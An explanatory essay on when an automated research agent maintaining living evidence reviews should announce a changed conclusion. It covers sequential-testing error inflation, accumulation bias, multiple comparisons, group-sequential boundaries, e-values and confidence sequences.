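# When an automated research agent should announce that a conclusion has changed

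## What counts as a change in a conclusion

An automated research agent is an AI system that searches for evidence, analyses it and maintains written conclusions with little human help. A conclusion is the answer the agent currently gives its readers to a stated question, such as whether a drug works. The agent keeps reading after it publishes, and it will eventually find evidence that casts doubt on a published conclusion. It then has to decide whether to tell its readers. Announcing changes too soon or too often raises false alarms, but waiting lets people go on acting on a finding that no longer holds.

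Human reviewers have faced a version of this problem for decades. In a systematic review, researchers fix a question and the rules for which studies qualify, look for every study that meets those rules, and report what the studies show together. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies on the same question and usually gives more weight to more precise studies. *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024) cites an assessment of 100 reviews in which the median review needed an update after 5.5 years, but 23% were out of date within two years and 7% were already out of date when they were published.

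A living systematic review is one that its authors keep updating as relevant new evidence appears. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of health research, asks teams writing living reviews to search the main databases every month and to decide in advance when new evidence will go into the review (Cochrane, 2019). The approach spread during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in November 2026 Cochrane added the first chapter on it to its methods handbook.

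AI agents now do some of this work from end to end. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a pipeline of agents that tracks whether people perform better with generative AI than without it. One agent follows citations forwards and backwards from the papers already in the analysis. Others screen abstracts, read full texts and extract the numbers, which the pipeline then pools. The pipeline reruns on a schedule, and each newly included paper becomes a starting point for the next search. By 26 October 2026, the agents had processed 15,495 records and kept 420 papers with 1,955 separate results. Humans checked only 30 papers for each stage, which the paper calls a sanity check.

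*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes AgentSLR, a similar workflow that produced living reviews for nine pathogens on the World Health Organization's priority list. The paper concludes that AgentSLR still needs human supervision. It tested five models that were current at the turn of 2026, including GPT-5.2, and none scored above 0.67 out of 1 on average at extracting the correct values from papers.

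### The hospital example

Suppose an agent follows a treatment meant to shorten hospital stays. Doctors match patients in pairs by age, diagnosis and severity, and a coin toss decides which of the two gets the treatment. The agent records whether the treated patient leaves hospital first. If the treatment does nothing, the treated patient leaves first in half the pairs (ignoring ties). Ten new pairs come in each month, and the agent then analyses all the data it has so far. Each of these monthly analyses is called a look. The agent's published conclusion is "no clear benefit".

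The agent computes a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if the treatment did nothing. If the p-value is below 5%, the agent writes "works". Writing this when the treatment has no effect is a type I error. The cut-off limits the risk of that error to 5% if the agent looks at the data once, but the risk rises if it looks every month.

| | After 50 pairs | After 100 pairs | After 100 pairs, one record corrected |
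|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patient left first | 26 | 60 | 61 |
| Estimate | 52% | 60% | 61% |
| Belief that the treatment helps | 61% | 98% | 99% |
| p-value | 0.89 | 0.057 | 0.035 |
| Verdict | no clear benefit | no clear benefit | works |

The estimate is the share of pairs in which the treated patient left first. The belief is the probability that the true share exceeds one half, assuming that every share from 0 to 100% was equally likely at the start. Between the 50th and the 100th pair, the estimate rose by eight points and the belief rose from not much above 50% to nearly 100%, but the verdict did not change. Then a clerk found that one pair had been entered the wrong way round. Correcting it moved the estimate by one point and the belief by about the same amount, yet this reversed the verdict.

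A recommendation is also a separate matter, because it depends on costs and side effects as well as evidence. The agent has data on who left first but not on how much earlier they left, so the treatment could "work" at 61% but save each patient only an hour, which few hospitals would pay for. A price cut could also change "do not use" to "use" without any new patient data.

### The same gap in published results

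Both patterns occur in real meta-analyses. Hedges' g, a common measure of an effect, is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In 2024, before they automated the work, Vaccaro and colleagues estimated the gain from adding AI to a human at 0.64. The October 2026 run estimated it at 0.53. Compared with the better of the human and the AI working alone, the combination scored −0.23 in 2024 and −0.35 in 2026. Both estimates fell by more than a tenth of a standard deviation, but neither conclusion changed. People still do better with AI than without it, and the combination still does worse than the better of the two alone.

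*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case. An agent system tested whether messages written by language models persuade people better than messages written by humans, and concluded that they do (g = 0.143, p < 0.001). The benchmark was a meta-analysis by human experts, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which had found no significant difference (g = 0.02, p = 0.530).

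Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar because they differ by 0.12 and earlier work on reanalyses had tolerated differences of up to 0.20. That tolerance seems generous, since it is larger than either estimate. The human result's p-value of .530 also implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.09, which barely overlaps the agent's interval of 0.059 to 0.226. Still, both teams could be describing their numbers correctly. If an agent had published the human result first and its own second, someone checking only whether the estimate stayed within that tolerance would have seen no change, even though the verdict had reversed.

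### Where a change comes from

The two persuasion analyses had five studies in common. The agent system added three more. One had appeared after the human team's search ended, so it was new evidence. Another was a preprint from a site the human team had not searched, which is a difference in method. The third measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them. The human review's lead author judged it not directly relevant, and the agent was wrong to include it. The system also missed two studies that the human team had included. The pooled number doesn't show which of these differences produced the new verdict, so an agent that announced "the evidence has changed" would have reported only one of the possible causes.

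The most familiar cause of a changed conclusion is new evidence about a fact that has stayed the same. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran an AI workflow over an entire issue of twelve Cochrane reviews in two days. According to the revised abstract, the workflow found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original authors' 64. After two people checked the outputs, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Three of the twelve conclusions therefore changed, but some of the extra studies may have existed when the original teams searched, in which case the old conclusions rested on incomplete evidence from the start.

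Sometimes a conclusion changes because the fact itself has changed. For example, a treatment that used to save two days may save none after a hospital adopts a new discharge policy. In *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, Martin and Van Durme (2026) use a distinction that Katsuno and Mendelzon drew in 1991. "Revision" means learning more about an unchanged world, and "update" means catching up with a world that has changed. A change point is the moment when the fact changes. Under revision, last year's pairs are as good as this year's, but after a change point, the older pairs pull the estimate towards an answer that is no longer true.

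It can be hard to tell which has happened. In the hospital example, the treated patient left first in 26 of the first 50 pairs and in 34 of the next 50. The true rate may have been about 60% all along, or it may have been 50% until something changed at the hospital and 68% afterwards. A steady rate would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in ten, so the data suggest a change but don't establish one. The *AutoAnalysis* figures are ambiguous in the same way. The 2024 analysis covered mostly traditional AI and the 2026 one only generative AI, with almost no studies in common, so the drop from 0.64 to 0.53 doesn't necessarily mean that the earlier figure was wrong about the systems of its day.

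A source can also fail. When a journal corrects or retracts a study, Cumpston and Flemyng advise reviewers to remove data that look wrong or fabricated, report the removal, and check other eligible studies by the same people. An agent can do this quickly only if it has recorded which conclusions rest on which source. *PACMI* (2026) applies this idea, which is an old one in AI and database research, to the stored memories of language-model agents. When a premise fails, the system withdraws what depended on it.

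A conclusion can also change because the methods change. A Cochrane review of steroids for tuberculous meningitis split its combined outcome, "death or disability", into two separate outcomes, which made the effect on each clearer and required no new patients. An AI agent's conclusions can also change through run-to-run variation, because the agent may repeat the same task on the same evidence and get a different answer. This happens to a much smaller degree with human teams.

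It matters to the reader which of these causes changed the conclusion. A doctor who withheld the treatment last spring acted correctly if the fact itself changed in June. But if the agent had relied on a fabricated study, the doctor acted on a mistake and may want to know what else came from the same source.

### Internal state, published text and announcement

An agent's assessment of a claim can change without any reader noticing. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its evidence in a file outside the language model, where it labels each fact as supporting, refuting or neutral towards a claim. Such a file can change at every step, but it is part of the agent's internal state, and nobody has acted on it yet.

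People act on the published text. Martin and Van Durme propose that an agent should never edit it without a two-part record that lists the claims that are new or conflict with the document and shows how the wording would change. A human reviewer can then accept or reject each claim. Their experiments had no reviewer, so the system held back every conflicting claim and left the existing text alone. That default is cautious, but it holds back claims that contradict the published conclusion, which are the kind that might call for an announcement.

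An announcement actively tells readers that a conclusion has changed, so silent edits and log entries do not count. Vaccaro and colleagues based the figures in their paper on the data of 26 October 2026 and warn that the public dashboard will diverge from them as new studies come in. Someone who reads only the paper will not see those changes.

Cochrane more deliberately separates a review's text from notices about it. After each monthly search, the editors add an entry to a "What's New" table on the review's page. If the search found nothing, they give the search date and confirm that the conclusions are up to date. If it found a study that is unlikely to matter, they mention the study, and the authors add it to the review later. If it found something likely to matter, they warn that an update is coming and leave the review unchanged until the authors have done the full analysis. Readers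 can therefore learn that a conclusion is in doubt before anyone claims that it has changed, but they have to return to the page to find out, so the table is more like a log than an announcement.

Developers of AI tools for living reviews have mostly worked on stages other than publishing updates. Song, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI*, found 24 studies that used AI or partly automated tools in such reviews. Twenty applied the tools to extracting data and judging the risk of bias, and one dealt with publishing updates. In the AgentSLR workflow, the instructions for writing an outbreak report end with a placeholder for a change log.

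### False alarms, missed changes and delay

A false alarm occurs when the agent announces a change but the earlier conclusion is still right. A missed change occurs when the conclusion no longer holds and the agent doesn't announce it. Suppose the hospital agent checks the data only once, after 100 pairs, and announces a benefit if the treated patient left first in enough of them. The table gives the chance of each error, assuming a true rate of 60% if the treatment works.

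| Announce a benefit at | False alarm, if the treatment does nothing | Missed change, if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 56 or more | 14% | 18% |
| 61 or more | 1.8% | 54% |
| 66 or more | 0.1% | 87% |

With a fixed amount of data, moving the bar to lower one error rate raises the other. More data can lower both. With 400 pairs and the bar at 220, both error rates fall below 3%. But at ten pairs a month, that takes 40 months instead of 10, and during the extra two and a half years hospitals withhold a treatment that works. Detection delay is the time from when a change is real, or when the evidence for it is sufficient, until it is announced.

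The "or" in that definition covers two cases, which start the clock at different times. If the treatment has always worked, nothing in the world changed, and it makes sense to start the clock in the month the evidence became strong enough. If a new discharge policy made the treatment effective in June, the clock starts in June, before the agent has seen any pair that could reveal the change, so some delay is unavoidable however good the agent is. The wording of the conclusion can also be ambiguous. "No clear benefit" can mean either that the treatment does not help or that nobody has yet shown that it does. If the treatment has always worked, the first claim was never true, but the second was true until the evidence came in. Readers who take the phrase in the first sense will therefore think the agent was slower than it was by its own accounting.

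### When one proof settles the question

The discussion so far assumes that evidence builds up gradually, which is often untrue in mathematics. In the eighteenth century, Euler made a conjecture which implies that four positive fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. An agent maintaining that conclusion in 1965 could have pointed to nearly two hundred years without a known counterexample. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found one by computer: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. This single counterexample, which anyone can check in a few minutes, is enough to disprove the conjecture.

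Here there is no estimate that could drift or sit near a cut-off, so the belief and the verdict change together. The cause is new evidence about a fixed fact. A recommendation might survive, since someone who needed the rule only for smaller totals can keep using it. *EvoBelief* (2026) gives an agent a similar standard for what it learns in experiments. A statement counts as established only if the agent fixed its prediction before the test, the test confirmed the prediction, and no counterexample stands. This standard suits claims about every case, but it would make no sense for the hospital agent, whose claim is about a rate. That agent saw the treated patient leave second in 40 of 100 pairs and was right to treat none of them as a refutation.

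False alarms are still possible because a proof may have a gap or may establish something slightly different from the sentence the agent published. So the agent still has a reason to wait, but for a check rather than more data, and the detection delay is the time the check takes. The more arguments the agent has tried, the more checking it needs. If a checker wrongly passes one bad argument in a thousand, a pass is strong evidence when the agent has tried only one argument. If the agent has submitted a thousand bad arguments, the chance that at least one passed is about 63%, so an argument that passes after that many attempts needs a second, independent check before anyone announces the result.

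## How repeated checking produces false changes

The 5% limit on type I errors holds only for a single test on an amount of data fixed in advance. If an agent keeps testing as data accumulate, each further test is another opportunity for the result to cross the significance threshold by chance. A more severe form of this problem arises when an agent submits a thousand bad proofs to an imperfect checker.

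Suppose 1,000 copies of the hospital agent each follow a treatment that does nothing. At the first look, after ten pairs, the p-value falls below 5% only if at least nine of the pairs go the same way, which happens to 21 of the agents on average. By the second look, 54 have crossed the cut-off at least once. The count reaches 101 by the fifth look and 143 by the tenth.

Of the 143 agents whose p-value fell below 5% at some point, only 35 have a p-value below 5% at the tenth look. The other 108 crossed the cut-off earlier and drifted back. If they announced a change when they crossed, their data no longer support it. About half of the 143 crossings favour the treatment and the rest count against it, so the risk of falsely announcing a benefit is about 7%, compared with 1.8% for an agent that looks once, after 100 pairs.

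These figures are fairly low because pairs come in whole numbers, so no split of ten pairs gives a p-value of exactly 5%. The actual risk at each monthly look is between 2% and 4.5%. If the agent measured something continuous, such as hours in hospital, each look would carry the full 5% risk. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the results for that case in 1969. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003) reprints their results for ten looks or more, and Skovlund's *Analyser underveis i randomiserte studier* (2021) gives those for two and five. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every look used new data.

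| Looks | Chance of at least one false crossing | If the looks shared no data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

The real risk grows more slowly than the last column because successive looks share most of their data. For example, nine-tenths of the data at the tenth look were already included in the ninth. Most of the increase therefore comes early, and the risk nearly triples by the fifth look.

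The type of data matters less than one might expect. In *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, Skovlund (1998) simulated 10,000 trials comparing how long patients survived and also found a false positive rate of about 14% with five looks.

An agent can raise its error rate just by analysing the same data in smaller batches. With 100 pairs and a useless treatment, a single check at the end produces a false crossing 3.5% of the time, and ten monthly checks produce at least one 14% of the time. Checking after every pair raises the rate to 23%, according to Ludbrook's table. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) reports a similar rate from a simulation. Rechecking unchanged data does not add to this risk.

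Delays in getting data used to give human researchers some protection from this, but an automated agent removes those delays. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, point out that in the 1970s a trial's data were seldom ready in time for anyone to analyse them early.

Simmonds, Salanti and colleagues describe the same problem for living systematic reviews in *Living Systematic Reviews* (2017). They consider ordinary methods good enough if a review only summarises the current evidence, but advise more caution if people will base decisions on whether the result is significant. They also call the inflation of the false-positive rate modest when a review gets only one or two updates. An agent that adds new studies every month exceeds that number in its third month.

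### If the agent never stops looking

The table stops at 37%, but the risk of a false change keeps rising towards 100% as the agent keeps checking. A 5% cut-off sits 1.96 standard errors from "no effect", where one standard error is the typical distance that chance alone moves the result. After 100 pairs, the count of treated patients who left first may be a little high or low. By 10,000 pairs, those first 100 are 1% of the data and barely affect the result, so the test has close to a fresh 5% chance of error. The same happens again at a million pairs. If the agent never stops, it gets an endless supply of nearly fresh chances of error, so the probability of avoiding them all shrinks to zero.

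By the law of the iterated logarithm, if a treatment has no effect, the result after n pairs will be nearly √(2 ln ln n) standard errors from zero infinitely often. That distance grows without limit as n increases, so the result eventually passes any fixed cut-off. Error Statistics' *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who had been telling colleagues since 1950 that a researcher who could choose when to stop could be sure of rejecting a true hypothesis.

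But the growth is extremely slow. The formula gives 1.97 standard errors at a thousand pairs, 2.29 at a million and 2.46 at a billion. Good thought the objection more theoretical than practical. In a passage quoted on Science 2.0, he estimated that being reasonably sure of reaching three standard errors would take billions of years of sampling. Even at the ordinary 5% cut-off, only about 8% of the agents that have not yet crossed do so with each doubling of the number of looks beyond 50. At that pace, it would take more than a hundred million looks for 90% of them to cross. The certainty of eventually crossing is a good reason not to trust a fixed cut-off in principle, but an agent's actual false alarms will mostly come from its first few dozen looks.

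### When earlier results decide what gets studied

Even an agent that analyses the evidence only once can go wrong, because some of the studies it combines may exist only because earlier ones looked promising. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2019) calls this accumulation bias. Researchers tend to follow up encouraging results and drop discouraging ones, so earlier results affect how many studies there are to combine. They can also affect when someone combines them, for example if a striking new trial prompts a review. Accumulation bias would remain even if every study were published, so it is different from publication bias, in which researchers finish studies but don't publish the disappointing ones.

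Their main example is a "gold rush" in which significant good news always leads to another study and significant bad news never does. An inconclusive first study leads to a second one 10% of the time. Apply this to 10,000 useless treatments, each with one study:

- By chance, 250 first studies show a significant benefit, and all of them get a follow-up.
- Another 250 show significant harm, and none of them do.
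- The other 9,500 are inconclusive, and 950 of them get a follow-up.

This leaves 1,200 treatments with two studies each. If someone combines each pair once and applies the usual 5% test, about 85 of the 250 pairs that began with a false positive will be significant, as will about 33 of the other 950. That makes about 118 errors out of 1,200, or 10%, even though nobody tested a pair more than once or hid a study.

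The second study in each pair is an unbiased sample, and testing it alone would give the intended 5% false-positive rate. The bias comes from the first study, which helped determine whether there would be a pair.

The error rate rises to 23% with three studies, 40% with four and 53% with five. After the first study, inconclusive results lead to another study only 2% of the time. By the fifth study, the average combined result for a useless treatment is 2.0 standard errors, which is past the cut-off.

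ter Schure and Grünwald chose extreme values to make the effect visible, and they say so. The size of the problem depends heavily on those values. If half of the inconclusive first studies got a follow-up instead of a tenth, the error rate for two studies would be back at about 5%. However, two-thirds of the errors would then favour the treatment, when a fair test would split them evenly. In *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, ter Schure and Grünwald (2021) write that hardly any meta-analysis has valid control of type I error when strategic decisions determine which trials accumulate. That seems right about the guarantee, but it doesn't follow that the typical error rate is anywhere near 53%.

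An agent can add to this bias through its own schedule. If it searches every month but reruns the full analysis only when a new study looks important, and it judges importance partly by what the study found, the results influence when it tests. Its published conclusions may also influence which trials get funding. Preventing this would be wasteful, since researchers should check what is already known before they start a trial. But this influence means the agent usually can't work out how the studies it finds came to exist, so it can't calculate the right correction for an ordinary p-value.

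### From many looks to many questions

So far, the agent has maintained one conclusion, but a real agent might maintain hundreds, and each adds another chance of error. With 14 independent questions whose answers have not changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a single round of tests at the 5% level is 51%. The number of questions grows quickly if the hospital agent also reports results by age, sex and ward. Shaffer's *Multiple Hypothesis Testing* traces this concern to Cournot, who observed in 1843 that nothing limits the number of features by which one can divide a population.

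Suppose an agent tests each of 1,000 conclusions once, and 20 of them have really changed. Its tests detect 80% of real changes and raise a false alarm for 5% of unchanged conclusions. The agent therefore announces 16 real changes and 49 false ones (5% of 980), so only about a quarter of its announcements are right.

This is compatible with a 5% error rate because the two percentages have different denominators. The type I error rate is the share of unchanged conclusions that trigger an alarm. A reader who receives an announcement wants to know what share of alarms are right, and that depends on the base rate b, the fraction of conclusions that have really changed:

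share of alarms that are right = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.05(1 − b))

| Really changed, out of 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 59 | 47 | 47 | 50% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

When real changes are rare, detecting more of them barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. If the agent found all 20 changes, that share would rise only from 25% to 29%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 62% if detection stayed at 80%, but keeping detection at that level would require more data.

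Repeated checking raises the false-alarm rate. After ten checks at a 5% cut-off, the rate is 19%, which means 186 false alarms among the 980 unchanged conclusions. Even if the agent also caught every real change, fewer than one in ten of its announcements would be right.

The base rate also depends on how long the agent waits between rounds. In the assessment that Cumpston and Flemyng cite, 23% of reviews were out of date within two years, or roughly 1% a month. If an agent tested 1,000 conclusions every month, using only that month's new data, about one in seven of its alarms would be correct. If it tested them every two years, using the new data from that whole period, more than four in five would be correct, but some readers would wait almost two years to hear of a change. Both proportions are probably too high, because a review can need new studies without needing a new conclusion.

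The 49 false alarms are an average and may not be spread evenly over time. If many conclusions rest on the same few studies, one unlucky result could trigger many of them at once. Readers might mistake these for independent evidence that something had changed.

### What the figures assume

The figures for repeated looks apply to an agent that uses the same cut-off at every look. Stricter cut-offs can bring the overall risk of a false change back down to 5%, but they somewhat delay the announcement of real changes.

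They also assume that the agent announces a change the first time the result crosses the cut-off. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) proposes waiting until a result has been significant at several looks, which allows a looser cut-off at each. If a useless treatment has a 5% chance of being past the cut-off at each of ten looks, it will be past it at an average of 0.5 looks. So at most 10% of useless treatments can be past it at five or more looks, compared with the 19% that cross at least once. But an agent that requires five significant looks can't announce anything before its fifth look, even if the treatment works very well.

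The figures assume that the treatment has no effect. If it works, a crossing in its favour is correct, and frequent looks help the agent find the benefit sooner. The estimated effect will still tend to be too large, because a result is most likely to cross the cut-off when chance has pushed it upwards. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online statistics text, illustrates this with simulated trials that had a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations, up to ten looks and a corrected cut-off. Those that reached significance estimated the effect at 0.53 on average, about 50% too high.

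In the hospital example, the treatment crosses the threshold at the second look only if the treated patient leaves first in at least 15 of the first 20 pairs. If the true rate is 60%, an agent that announces a benefit at that point is right that the treatment works, but it will publish an estimate of at least 75%. The estimate will probably fall over the following months, and readers could mistake the drop for a second change.

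## Evidence thresholds that hold however often the agent looks

Stricter cut-offs can keep the overall risk of a false change at 5% even if an agent looks every month, but how strict they must be depends on what the agent knows in advance. Older methods mostly need a schedule or a final amount of data, and an agent that never stops reading has neither. Newer methods work without them, but their intervals are wider and the agent sometimes announces a change later.

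### Planned looks

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the first well-known method in the 1940s. His sequential probability ratio test compares two specific hypotheses after every observation. In the hospital example, one hypothesis could be that the treatment does nothing, so the treated patient leaves first in 50% of pairs, and the other that the treated patient leaves first in 60%. The agent calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are at 60% than at 50%. It stops when the ratio reaches either an upper limit, where it announces a benefit, or a lower limit, where it accepts that there is none.

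Wald set the upper limit at (1 − β)/α and the lower limit at β/(1 − α), where α and β are the tolerable risks of a false alarm and of missing a real effect. With α = 5% and β = 20%, the limits are 16 and 0.21. The test then takes about 95 pairs on average if the true rate is 60% and about 66 if it is 50%. A single test with the same risks needs about 153 pairs. The agent has to choose the two rates and the two risks, but it doesn't have to plan the number of looks.

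The lower limit is a problem for a living conclusion because an agent that accepts "no benefit" after 66 pairs has to ignore everything it reads later. If it keeps reading and still announces at 16, its risk of a false alarm can rise to 6.25%.

Trial statisticians usually plan a few looks instead of checking after every patient. In a group-sequential design, they set a boundary for each look so that the total risk of a false positive is 5%. Stuart Pocock's version (1977) uses the same boundary at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's version (1979) is very strict early and close to an ordinary test at the end. The table gives approximate boundaries for ten monthly looks.

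| Treated patient must leave first in | Of 20 pairs | Of 50 pairs | Of 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15 | 33 | 61 |
| Pocock | 16 | 35 | 63 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | cannot announce yet | 36 | 61 |

The O'Brien–Fleming design sets almost the same threshold at the last look as a test with only one look, but it rules out a very early announcement. It also doesn't stop the hospital agent's verdict from flipping when the clerk's correction moves the count from 60 to 61.

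Both designs assume a fixed schedule. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this with alpha spending, which treats the 5% as a budget. A function chosen in advance sets the share of the budget available once a given fraction of the planned data is in. The agent can then look at any time, but it still needs to know the planned total, and it has no valid test left once it has spent the budget.

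ter Schure and Grünwald illustrate this with CureVac's Covid-19 vaccine trial, which aimed to show that the vaccine prevented more than 30% of infections. The final analysis, after two planned interim looks, counted 83 infections in the vaccine group and 145 in the placebo group. That is an efficacy of 43%, but the adjusted interval ran from 25% to 57%, so the trial failed. Nobody could then add more patients and test again without breaking the error guarantee. An agent that uses alpha spending for a living conclusion will be in the same position on the day its planned total arrives.

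### Boundaries for reviews

Trial sequential analysis applies alpha spending to meta-analysis. It replaces a trial's planned size with a required information size, the number of participants the combined studies need to detect or reject a given effect. Reviewers then draw boundaries that apply until the evidence reaches that size. According to *STRIDER*, a review protocol on sildenafil for severe growth restriction in the womb, the evidence may be firm enough to make further trials unnecessary if the pooled result crosses a boundary early, but more trials are probably needed if it doesn't.

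According to the protocol *Digoxin versus placebo, no intervention, or other medical interventions for atrial fibrillation*, the required size depends on the expected effect, its variance, the two error risks and how much the effect varies between trials. The protocol assumes a 15% relative reduction in risk because a search found no suitable data on which to base the expected effect.

The required size depends heavily on such guesses. In the hospital example, detecting a true rate of 60% with 80% probability takes about 194 pairs (allowing for effects in either direction), while detecting 55% takes about 783. A reviewer who halves the expected effect roughly quadruples the required size, and a result that had crossed the boundary may no longer do so. If variation between trials accounts for half the variance of the pooled estimate, the usual adjustment doubles the required size.

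Reviewers often estimate this variation from the studies they already have. In *Effect of Vitamin D Supplementation on In Vitro Fertilization Outcomes*, a meta-analysis of five trials, the software entered the correction automatically. An agent that re-estimated the variation this way every month would get a new boundary with each new study, so a conclusion could change because the boundary had moved.

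Higgins, Whitehead and Simmonds (2010), in *Sequential methods for random-effects meta-analysis*, measure progress by the precision of the pooled estimate instead of the number of participants. A new study that disagrees sharply with the others can lower precision even though it adds participants, and their interval then widens. The reviewer must fix the significance level, the power and the smallest important effect in advance. In the version they prefer, the reviewer also supplies a starting estimate of how much the studies differ, based on earlier meta-analyses in the same field. In their simulations, this starting estimate carries about as much weight as one study.

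The simulation covered 36 scenarios, with 5,000 meta-analyses for each. The table gives the share that wrongly found a benefit from a useless treatment, which should be 2.5%.

| | About 5 studies | About 10 | About 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, same effect in every study | 4.8% | 7.5% | 9.7% |
| Sequential method, same effect in every study | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Sequential method, very different effects | 11.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% |
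| Sequential method with starting estimate, very different effects | 8.4% | 6.0% | 4.4% |

The correction works well when the studies agree. When they disagree, five studies give a poor estimate of how much the true effects vary, and the error rate is several times too high. The starting estimate only partly fixes this. An agent that takes on a new question will often have just a handful of studies, with conflicting results.

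The method also has a planned maximum amount of information, and Higgins and colleagues write that it is unclear how to proceed once that maximum is exceeded. They suggest keeping the last interval however much new data arrives, which would prevent a living conclusion from changing again.

### Betting against "no effect"

E-values don't require a planned total. They are easiest to understand as the winnings from a bet, which is how ter Schure and Grünwald present them.

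Suppose the hospital agent starts with €1 of play money and bets on each pair at even odds. Money on the right outcome doubles, and the agent loses the rest. It estimates that the treated patient will leave first in 60% of pairs, so it puts 60% of its money on that outcome and 40% on the other. Each bet then multiplies its money by 1.2 (0.6 × 2) if the treated patient leaves first, or by 0.8 (0.4 × 2) if the other patient does.

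If the treatment does nothing, the average factor is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, so the agent can't expect to make a profit. A large sum is therefore evidence that the treatment does something.

An e-value is a non-negative quantity, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test (the null hypothesis) is true. Each factor of 1.2 or 0.8 is an e-value. Their running product is an e-process, meaning that its expected value under the null hypothesis is still at most 1 whenever the agent stops, even if it bases that decision on the results so far. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) explains that the agent can also change its bet in response to earlier results, as long as it places each bet before seeing the outcome.

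The threshold comes from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the agent can announce a benefit when the e-process reaches 20.

To see why, suppose the agent stops betting as soon as it has €20. If the treatment does nothing, the expected value of the agent's final holdings is at most €1. If the chance of reaching €20 were above 5%, that outcome alone would contribute more than €1 to the expected value (20 × 5% = 1), so the chance must be at most 5%. This limit doesn't depend on how many looks there are or when they happen, so the agent can check after every pair indefinitely.

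With the data from the running example, the agent has €0.54 after 50 pairs and €7.49 after 100. The clerk's correction replaces one factor of 0.8 with 1.2, which raises the total to €11.23. That is still well short of €20, so this time the correction doesn't change the verdict. To announce after 100 pairs, it would need the treated patient to leave first in 63 of them. After 20 pairs, it would need 19. (This bet uses the whole 5% risk on finding a benefit. If the agent split it between benefit and harm, as the group-sequential table does, it would need 65 of 100.)

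If the true rate is 60%, the logarithm of the agent's money grows by 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201 per pair on average. Since ln 20 ≈ 3.00, reaching €20 takes about 149 pairs on average, or 15 months. Raising the threshold to €200 cuts the maximum false-alarm risk tenfold, to 0.5%, and raises the average to about 263 pairs, or about 77% more data.

The agent needs 149 pairs on average to reach €20, but the number varies widely. About half the time it gets there within roughly 120 pairs, and about one time in ten it needs more than 300. The average is still slightly lower than the 153 pairs that a single test needs. The single test also misses a true rate of 60% one time in five, while the betting agent will eventually announce it.

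Brannath and Fischer note that this procedure is Wald's test without the lower limit. They also show that e-values are formally equivalent to the adaptive designs that trial statisticians have used for decades. An ordinary 5% test differs in practice because it is like staking all of the agent's money, say €1, on a significant result. The bet pays €20 if the result is significant and nothing if it isn't. Its expected payout under the null hypothesis is €1, as it should be, but an agent that loses has nothing left for another bet.

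Ter Schure and Grünwald calculate that a bet on 50% efficacy against 30% would have been worth €1.84 at the end of the CureVac trial. That is weak evidence, but a later trial could have built on it. By the same calculation, the bet would have been worth about €118 million at the end of the Pfizer/BioNTech trial, which had 8 infections in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group.

The agent needs to choose its bet carefully, because betting on 60% makes money in the long run only if the true rate is above about 55%. At a true rate of 57%, reaching €20 takes about 376 pairs on average, and at 54% the agent may never announce a benefit that is real. One solution is to spread the initial €1 evenly over bets on every rate between 50% and 100%. Then any true rate above 50% will eventually lead to an announcement, but the agent needs slightly more successes to announce a benefit after 100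 pairs, 65 instead of 63.

### Intervals that hold at every look

Readers often want a range of plausible values as well as a verdict. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. To build one, the agent runs a separate bet against each possible value and keeps the values whose bets have not yet reached €20.

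After 60 successes in 100 pairs, the ordinary 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. A confidence sequence that gives equal weight to every possible success rate runs from 44% to 75%. The agent can publish an updated interval from this sequence every month. If it also bases its verdict on the sequence, it announces a benefit when the whole interval is above 50%.

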